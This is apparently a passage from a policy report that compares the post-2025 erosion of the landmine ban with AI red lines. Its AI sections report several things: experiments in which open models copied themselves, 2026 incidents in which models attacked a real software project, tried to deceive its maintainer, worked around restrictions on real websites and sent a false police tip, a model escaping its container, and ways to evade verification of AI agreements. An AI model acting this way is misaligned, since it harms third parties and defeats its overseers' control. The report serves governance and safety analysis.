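| 27 December 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland | 10 July |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland | 20 August |

These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and concordance in official statements had given little warning of them. All five countries had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. In October 2024 Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in reaffirming its commitment, less than six months before announcing that it would leave.

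The treaty used to cover all 27 EU members and 31 of NATO's 32 members. It now covers 22 in the EU and 26 in NATO. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines.

### Where the casualties are

MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a mine-clearance charity, reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, which are both outside the treaty, account for half the total. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 for Syria, where people are returning to contaminated land after the war.

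Most of the increase came from Syria, where the count rose by 587 while the world total rose by 650. Myanmar's count fell slightly. The European withdrawals cannot have caused the increase, since the first took effect in the last week of the year.

The total is also a poor measure of how well states are obeying the ban, because it includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and because a mine can kill or injure someone decades after it was laid. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a closer measure, though also a delayed one. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540. If the five countries lay mines now, the effect on civilians may not appear in the figures for years.

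### Why the five left before any war

A member that wants to leave must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it cannot leave until the conflict is over. This rule is meant to stop a government that is losing a war from dropping the ban just when civilians most need it.

But the rule also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early. Suppose it puts the chance of invasion over the next ten years at 10 per cent, values having mines in that war at 50, and puts the harm to its reputation from leaving the treaty at 3. If it could leave during a war, it would do best to wait, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that it never left. Because the rule stops it from leaving during a war, staying carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 3, so it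 leaves now.

The numbers are invented, but Finland's prime minister reasoned similarly. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat and that leaving the treaty would let it prepare for changes. The bar keeps members in if war surprises them, but it pushes members that expect a war to leave before it starts. Anyone drafting an exit clause, including one for an AI agreement, will face this trade-off.

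### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. Instead, it notified the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

Ukraine bases its argument on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says that when it accepted the mine ban, it was relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to use force against it. Russia's invasion removed that assurance.

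ICBL-CMC raises several objections to suspension, which seem decisive. Members promised never to use the mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty allows no reservations. It also bars a state at war from leaving, which would be pointless if that state could suspend its duties instead. Article 62 requires that the change be unforeseen, but a ban on a weapon of war obviously anticipates war.

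The campaigners also argue, less convincingly, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during a conflict. The article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter open.

This is formally an application dispute, since Ukraine accepts the ban in general but claims an exemption for its own situation. But almost any government at war could claim to be the victim of aggression. If the other members accepted that excuse, the treaty would bind its members mainly in peacetime, when they have little use for mines.

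### The case for leaving

The withdrawing states' position is easy to understand. Russia is outside the treaty and uses antipersonnel mines on a huge scale. In terms of the repeated-game condition, these states have no Russian restraint to lose by abandoning the ban. If Russia attacked, the harm from having kept the ban would fall entirely on them, and not on Portugal or New Zealand.

Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said in mid-2025 that Ukraine could not stay bound by limits when its enemy had none. *Afrique* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article republished by allAfrica, quotes him. It also reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the eastern border quickly if a conflict starts, and that Finnish officers say they would map every minefield and plan for its clearance.

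All five states also acted openly by announcing the decision to withdraw, getting their parliaments' approval, giving notice and waiting the required six months. The treaty gives them the right to withdraw, so other members have little reason to complain that they used it.

### The reply on military value and precedent

Critics of the withdrawals can cite the withdrawing countries' own militaries. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more efficient modern weapons existed, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that troops would have to watch the minefields day and night, even in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country did not currently need to withdraw. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical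 capability.

The Red Cross had reached a similar view through a study it commissioned in 1996, which looked at 26 conflicts and concluded that the mines' limited military usefulness did not justify the harm they did to civilians. The Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, responded to the withdrawals by rejecting the idea that any antipersonnel mine is safe. The treaty allows armies some alternatives, such as anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off remotely.

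This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The 1996 study came long before drones, and the fighting in Ukraine has changed during the war. Dense Russian minefields, which mixed antivehicle and antipersonnel mines, helped stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Later Russian attacks relied heavily on small groups of infantry, and in April 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted footage of drones apparently dropping mines to keep such groups away from its positions. Military analysts quoted in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) thought mines could help slow Russian advances.

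Still, the generals gave their advice when the full-scale war had already lasted nearly two years or more, and no public assessment explains what changed between December 2024 and March 2025. Finland completed a review that March but did not publish it. The four ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice", which is weaker than saying they needed the weapon. The military case for leaving is therefore unproven, though governments bordering Russia might reasonably decide to leave without proof.

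The argument from precedent is harder to answer. Simone Wisotzki, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, told Deutsche Welle that other members in similarly extreme situations might be tempted to follow, and that the precedent was especially dangerous because European states were setting it. The ICRC warns that "any step back risks reversing decades of humanitarian gains".

Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty and publicly objected to its neighbours' departure. Its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that bordering Russia does not by itself force a country to leave.

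### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

In the same months, Thailand was using the treaty to complain about mines near its border with Cambodia. On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol there set off a mine. A week later another soldier lost a leg, and four days of fighting between the two countries followed. Thailand said that Cambodian troops had recently laid the mines. Both countries are members of the treaty, so if Thailand was right, Cambodia had clearly violated it.

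Thailand used Article 8, which sets out these steps:

1. The accuser sends the UN Secretary-General a request for clarification, which he passes on. Thailand did this on 24 July and sent further information on 22 August.
2. The accused state has 28 days from receiving the request to answer. Cambodia replied in October.
3. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the members.
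4. The members can then send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts by a simple majority vote. No state has a veto.

The physical evidence favoured Thailand. The mines were PMN-2s, a type Thailand said it had never held. A British-based specialist who had worked in Cambodia examined photographs of them and judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia replied that they were old mines on its own side of the border and that no independent body had investigated. The objection about independence had some merit, since the Thai army had recovered the mines itself.

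The complaint led to a written answer but no public finding of responsibility. In September 2025 the two governments agreed to coordinate mine clearance along the border, but fighting broke out again that December. According to ABC News, the annual survey reported evidence of new mines there in November 2026 and attributed them to "unconfirmed actors".

Even so, the case reflects fairly well on the ban. Cambodia denied the act and never claimed a right to lay mines. Thailand, whose soldiers were losing limbs, neither left the treaty nor announced that it would lay mines in return. The main weakness was the slow response. Cambodia answered more than two months after the July fighting ended, and delay makes it harder for an inspector to tell a new mine from an old one. The members could fix this by agreeing in advance on a small team that can fly out within days of a complaint.

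### What the remaining parties can do

Objecting is the easiest response, and it matters most for Ukraine's suspension. Other governments cannot legally block a withdrawal, but they can refuse to recognise a suspension, and a later government may treat their silence as consent. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. At least 22 members and the group of African states expressed concern about the withdrawals. The 22 came from every inhabited continent and included seven NATO countries. Such varied support makes a norm more secure, but they were only about one member in seven, and ICBL-CMC called the overall reaction relatively muted.

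Objections alone were unlikely to keep Latvia in the treaty, because they did nothing about the threat from Russia. Allies might have kept it in by offering to pay for the alternatives that Latvia's commander preferred, on condition that Latvia stayed. The time to do this was early 2024, when withdrawal was already under discussion and the army still opposed it. Allies could now make the same offer to whichever member seems most likely to leave next.

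Some allies still have influence over the states that left. Canada leads the NATO force in Latvia, Britain the one in Estonia and Germany the one in Lithuania. All three remain members of the treaty, which forbids them to help anyone lay antipersonnel mines. They could state publicly which tasks their troops will refuse, such as transporting the mines or planning minefields. Defence ministries in the states bordering Russia would then have to weigh the mines against smooth cooperation with the allies they depend on.

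The remaining parties can also make it easier for states to return. The five states are still bound by the older protocol on fenced and marked minefields. They could also promise not to lay mines in peacetime, not to export them, and to review the decision every few years. Ukraine's legislation already contains criteria for deciding when the war has ended. Other members could ask Ukraine to commit to a date, counted from that point, for resuming its duties and destroying its stockpile. They should not have to accept the suspension as lawful to discuss how it ends.

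New members keep up the treaty's numbers but do less to strengthen the ban. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017, and Lebanon followed. The treaty now has only two fewer members than at the start of 2025. But the Marshall Islands has no army, whereas Finland and Poland have two of the larger ones in Europe. Lebanon's decision matters more, because it has hostile neighbours and has suffered badly from mines. Recruiting one more state in that position, such as South Korea or Georgia, would weaken the argument for leaving more than recruiting several distant island states.

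### Open withdrawal or secret violation

Secret violation damages trust more than open withdrawal does. Once members learn that one of them has cheated, they have to wonder whether others are cheating too, and every ambiguous incident becomes more dangerous. A state that withdraws openly gives the others at least six months to respond, and afterwards everyone knows which states are still bound.

Open withdrawal can damage a ban more than a hidden breach does. A government that hides a breach concedes that it ought to obey, and the others can condemn it, investigate and demand that it stop. Syria remained bound by the chemical weapons ban throughout, so inspectors still had the right to inspect its weapons when Assad fell. Nobody has a similar right over Poland's mines, because Poland has withdrawn from the landmine ban. A withdrawing state also has to defend its decision in public, so it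 argues that the ban is unsuitable for countries in danger, which comes close to a validity dispute.

The withdrawals have probably harmed the mine ban more than Ukraine's concealed use did, partly because of who left. The other members could have dismissed one isolated government as an outlier, but these five were respected members that had condemned Russia's mines, and other democracies regard them as peers. The evidence of Ukrainian mines around Izium led no other member to leave or to lay mines openly, whereas a fifth country decided to leave within two weeks of the joint statement of March 2025. This is only modest evidence, because fear of Russia explains much of the difference.

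Ukraine's suspension may set a worse precedent than withdrawal or secret cheating. A state that withdraws gives up its membership and has to wait for the withdrawal to take effect, and one that cheats in secret risks exposure. A state that suspends tries to remain a member while dropping its duties immediately, in the middle of a war. The other members should therefore focus their legal effort on contesting the suspension and spend their money on preventing further withdrawals.

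The ban survives for now, with a gap along Russia's border. Most states still obey it, and its members have declared that Ukraine remains bound. The next withdrawal will show more than the last five did about whether states are copying one another. Another country that fears Russia would probably be leaving because of the same threat, but a country in Africa, Asia or Latin America that left and cited the European example would be copying it.

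## AI red lines agreed so far and the first reported crossings

Because all members of the Mine Ban Treaty, including Ukraine, had accepted the same text, the others could tell Ukraine that it had no right to suspend its duties. Governments share no such text for AI. There is one regional law, a set of company promises, a few statements by heads of government, and a campaign for something stronger. People have nonetheless announced several times that AI has crossed a red line. Judging these announcements requires knowing which line existed at the time and whom it bound.

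### The existing lines, from most to least binding

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned social scoring, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and certain systems that sort or identify people by their faces and bodies. National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

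Companies made their own promises at the 2024 Seoul summit, which twenty organisations signed, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. Each signatory chooses its own thresholds and tests its own models.

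The companies put these promises into practice through safety frameworks, the best known of which are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks consist mostly of capability thresholds. OpenAI's rule for the highest level of hacking ability comes closest to a ban, since it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI sets the standard for those safeguards, so it largely controls how long a halt would last.

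In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding, but his wording varied within a single interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of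 military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is not binding. Its campaign page, run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any particular one. An AI system therefore cannot violate the Call, although people often cite it as if one could.

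| Line | Who is bound | Who would recognise a crossing | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act bans | Anyone who sells or uses AI in the EU | National regulators | An end to the practice, and possibly a fine |
| Seoul commitments | 20 organisations, voluntarily | Each company, by its own thresholds | Safeguards, or in the extreme case no model |
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | The same company | Safeguards, and occasionally a halt |
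| US-China statements | Two governments, politically | Nobody in particular | Nothing specified |
| Global Call | Nobody | Nobody yet | Nothing, until governments agree on lines |

Other governments have added little that binds the companies building the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until somebody misuses a system.

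### Where the Global Call stands

The Global Call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers hoped states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February, refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and finish the year with a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement that opened treaty talks. By early December there was no agreement.

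Governments have come closest to agreeing on red lines in two texts. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but do not specify the thresholds.

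Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated 9 November, promise a common framework for evaluating models and better reporting of incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. The declaration forbids nothing and sets no threshold. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, one of the Global Call's two organisers, complained that the text is too weak.

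On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His target date falls almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, which governments will almost certainly miss. Trump told the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

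Many governments now agree in general terms that humans must stay in control of AI, but they have not agreed on what a developer must never build. Government support is also weakest in the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models.

### What counts as a crossing

Only a violation of a line already in force counts as a crossing, so a company that reaches a capability threshold and adds the promised safeguards has not crossed a line. A company can also move its line by rewriting the rule. This is legitimate if the old rule was badly drawn, but it can also hide an otherwise obvious crossing, so the date of the change matters.

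### The self-replication claim of December 2024

Four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a crossing in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan et al., 2024). They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and respond to errors. They then told it to replicate itself and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model ended up running on the machine.

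Llama copied itself in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Ten trials each are too few to show that Qwen was better, since two equally able models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. But one clear success is enough to show that a model can copy itself. In further tests, the researchers told the models to copy themselves if they noticed an impending shutdown, or to have each copy make another.

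Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had set this red line earlier in 2024, when they met in Beijing and declared that AI systems should not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless humans explicitly approved and helped. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proof, but it did not bind Meta or Alibaba.

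Whether the models crossed this line depends on whether it bans a capability or a behaviour. If it bans the capability, they arguably crossed it, because they copied themselves without human assistance. If it bans the behaviour, they did not, because a human had asked them to do it.

Critics also argued that the task was too easy. The model's files were already on the machine, no security protected them, and any user could have copied them by hand. OpenAI and Google had rated the self-replication risk of their own, stronger models as low because their tests involved harder steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. The Global Call's page cites a forecast from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation that AI might be able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. The forecasters evidently had in mind something harder than copying files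 on one computer.

The UK AI Security Institute later published a better test, *RepliBench* (2025), which divides self-replication into component skills, such as obtaining a model's files, renting computers and staying active on them. The best model tested had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But it struggled with some necessary steps, such as passing identity checks, and the institute concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

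The Fudan result is a real finding about a narrow ability, but it does not show that models can escape their developers' control. It is more discouraging as a test of the red line, because third parties barely reacted. Both models stayed available, and no government penalised either company. The red line remains popular, and the Global Call still lists self-replication among its examples. Better tests have improved implementation, but nobody can measure compliance until the parties decide whether the red line forbids having the ability or using it.

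### Models that reached company thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI applied their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies did more to block dangerous requests and tightened security.

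Neither company crossed a line by doing this. Both acted before they had proof. Thresholds should work this way, because a developer that waits for proof may not have it until an attack happens. On this evidence, compliance was fairly good, though the companies were the main judges of their own safeguards.

The judgement is harder when a company decides that a model has *not* reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the automatic tests for this had become too easy for the model. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which it described in the system card, the safety report published with the model.

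Eleven of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to become a substitute for such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

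Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested that the model might have reached the threshold, so the count could only fall. The follow-up may well have corrected real mistakes, but if some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. Anthropic had also changed the kind of staff it surveyed, from heavy users of the previous model to a more general group, so the two surveys are hard to compare. It would have been fairer to question everyone again, or to have an outsider do it. Anthropic acknowledged that such assessments would probably become much more ambiguous.

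### Companies that moved their lines

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to stop treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, so the leading companies disagree even about which dangers need a red line. The Global Call includes superhuman persuasion among its possible red lines.

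Anthropic made a smaller change shortly before it activated the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, narrowing their security requirements. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the model's files. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but when a company lowers a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is fixing the standard or avoiding it.

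The largest change came in February 2026. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

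Anthropic argued that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. This is a serious point, and it follows the logic of the repeated game, because a developer loses little by abandoning a restraint that nobody else shares. But Anthropic was also disputing the rule's validity, since it claimed that the rule should not bind any company acting alone, not that the rule did not cover its next model.

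The change was closer to an open withdrawal than to a violation, since Anthropic announced it. But unlike Latvia, which had to give six months' notice before leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, a company can rewrite its framework overnight. The concordance indicator fell for the promise to stop, while the implementation indicator improved a little through the new reports. Third parties could criticise the company but had no agreed penalty to impose.

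Anthropic did keep some limits on how customers use its models. According to the Global Call's page, its $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and in early 2026 the company refused to remove those limits. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Their support is good evidence that the norm extends beyond one firm, although it does not commit their employers.

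OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said it now requires evidence-based arguments that its strongest models are safe, and a review at each stage, from research to staff use to release. The stricter rules followed a run of incidents that the older frameworks had failed to prevent.

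### The incidents of 2026

Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. It had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

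In the institute's most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, so the model had not simply mistaken a real target for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

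Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On 9 October it reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

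OpenAI reacted more drastically. On 20 September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now trains its leading models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

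It is unclear whether these incidents crossed a red line. The models broke limits that their testers had set, so they crossed behaviour lines in the ordinary sense. But no international agreement covered the conduct, and the companies' frameworks dealt mainly with models' capabilities. Nobody disputed the central facts, because the parties responsible published them. This is a great improvement on the denials over Syria and Ukraine, though outsiders know only about the incidents that someone chose to disclose.

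Third parties reacted much more strongly than they had after the Fudan paper. The 22 leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Five days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Paris Declaration commits developers to shutdown mechanisms that also work "during training and internal use", which is where the incidents had occurred. The leaders' call mentions the incidents directly, but the timing does not prove that they caused all of these responses.

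Concordance and implementation therefore improved after the incidents, much as they did for nuclear safeguards after 1991. Compliance is still doubtful. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can voluntarily stop for 11 days, but not that anyone else could make it stop or that it would accept a longer halt while a rival was catching up.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act.

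Abuse involving Grok, the social network X's chatbot, almost certainly prompted the ban. The Commission's original proposal for the amendments, in November 2025, did not include one. Around the end of December, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature, and the Commission opened an investigation under a different law. By March 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments had added a ban to their versions of the amendments.

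The EU had not yet banned nudification apps at the time of the Grok case, so Grok did not violate the ban. Such apps had existed since at least 2019, and thousands of smaller abuses had not led to an EU-wide ban. The Grok case, which was very visible, led to one within a year. The rule was also easy to write, since the harm is obvious and the apps have hardly any legitimate use.

The ban has wide support and the force of law, but it is too recent for anyone to judge compliance. That will be easier once regulators have had time to impose fines. The same package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases to August 2028, so European governments were willing to tighten one restriction while delaying others.

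### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw both models, which became available again on 1 July. The department's action was the most forceful taken against an AI developer in 2026, but it was not a response to any published red line.

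The directive was legally based on who could access the two models. European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026), a press release from an industry group, describes it as blocking foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took the models offline to comply, presumably because it could not reliably identify users' nationalities, and said it did not believe the restrictions were warranted. An export control can be based on fears about what a model can do, but it does not establish that the developer broke a safety commitment.

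Concern about the models' hacking ability probably played a part. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but criticised the measure as "strictly nationalist". The European AI Forum treated the loss of access as the main problem and called for an urgent summit on making Europe less dependent on American AI.

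The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, which no other body in the table above has done. It does less to establish a rule. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information. Other developers could see that the administration was prepared to act, but it had not published which abilities would bring the same treatment or what they would have to do to return a model to the market.

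## Where the comparison between weapons and AI holds and where it fails

The record of weapons bans is a guide to AI only if the two are alike in the ways that affected what happened after a violation. Anyone who draws lessons from one for the other is assuming most of the following:

1. A first violation leaves other parties time to respond.
2. They can undo it.
3. They can see it.
4. The violator gains little.
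5. The forbidden act revolts people.
6. The violator is a state.

Some of these assumptions fail even for certain weapons, and how well they fit AI depends on the red line.

### Time to respond

The sarin attack on Ghouta killed hundreds of people but did not weaken anyone's ability to respond. The United States and Russia took 24 days to agree on a plan to remove Assad's chemical weapons, and the delay did not make the weapons harder to remove.

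An AI system that escaped its developer's control might not allow 24 days. If it copied itself to other computers and the number of copies doubled daily, there would be almost 17 million after 24 days. The copies would soon run short of suitable machines, because leading models need expensive chips, but even a few hundred copies in several countries would be hard to shut down.

The escapes so far have been less alarming. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that in July an internal OpenAI model broke out of its container, the software meant to confine it, and compromised a third party. As far as the public record shows, developers could still switch off every model involved in the incidents of 2026. This is only weak evidence that they could switch off future models, which may be better at hiding what they are doing.

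Slow institutions are a problem even without an escape. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. According to Field, that length has doubled about every six months since 2019. The official finding on the gas attack in Douma took four years and nine months. If the trend continued and a finding about an AI model took as long, nobody would still be using that model, and AI systems would be completing tasks about 700 times as long.

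### Undoing the violation

Governments can destroy weapons by burning nerve agent and blowing up mines. The nearest equivalent for AI is to delete a model or take it offline, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This works as long as the developer has the only copy.

A government can no longer recall an AI model once its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a thief steals them, because anybody with a copy can make more. No government could now recall the two models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests, because anyone could download them.

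Knowledge is even harder to remove. When one developer shows that a method works, its rivals learn that the method is worth paying for. The same was true of the atomic bomb after 1945, but a state that knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. Advanced chips play a similar role for AI, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing power, so a limit on chips would have to be tightened regularly.

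### Seeing the violation

A large underground explosion registers on seismometers in other countries, and sarin leaves traces in soil and blood. A leading AI training run also has physical signs, since it needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity. But from the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one answering customers' questions.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how five international security arrangements handled inspection and non-compliance. Under the first START treaty on nuclear arms, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could permanently monitor certain sites and check every vehicle large enough to hold a forbidden item. That method would not work for an AI model, which fits on a few storage drives.

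In two of the five cases, people other than inspectors made the most important discoveries. Defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Employees may also be the best source on what an AI company does internally, so a red line would be easier to enforce if the law protected employees who report violations.

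*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by four of the same researchers, reviews ten ways to detect an unauthorised AI training run or data centre. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or developers, or special chips that report their location or activity. The review also describes ways to evade each method. Field more recently judged that verifying an AI treaty is possible, but that the necessary technical infrastructure does not yet exist at scale.

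How much inspectors could establish depends on what the red line limits:

| Limit on | What they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a training run | Chips, electricity use, computing records | A run split between sites, or a more efficient method |
| A model's abilities | Results of tests on the model | A model nobody submits, or an ability the tests fail to bring out |
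| Use inside a company | Logs and staff testimony | Altered logs, or staff who are afraid to talk |
| Use against people | Victims' accounts and the system's output | Who operated the system |

Internal use may become the largest gap. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend or expected something in between.

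Technical methods are also useless if governments refuse inspection. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI companies have many such secrets. Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need rivals who trust each other somewhat and have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating. In AI, the United States and China have a great deal to lose but don't trust each other much.

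### What the violator gains

Scharre and Lamberth argue that bans are more likely to last when a weapon's usefulness is small compared with its horror. Advanced AI may be far more useful than any of the weapons considered here.

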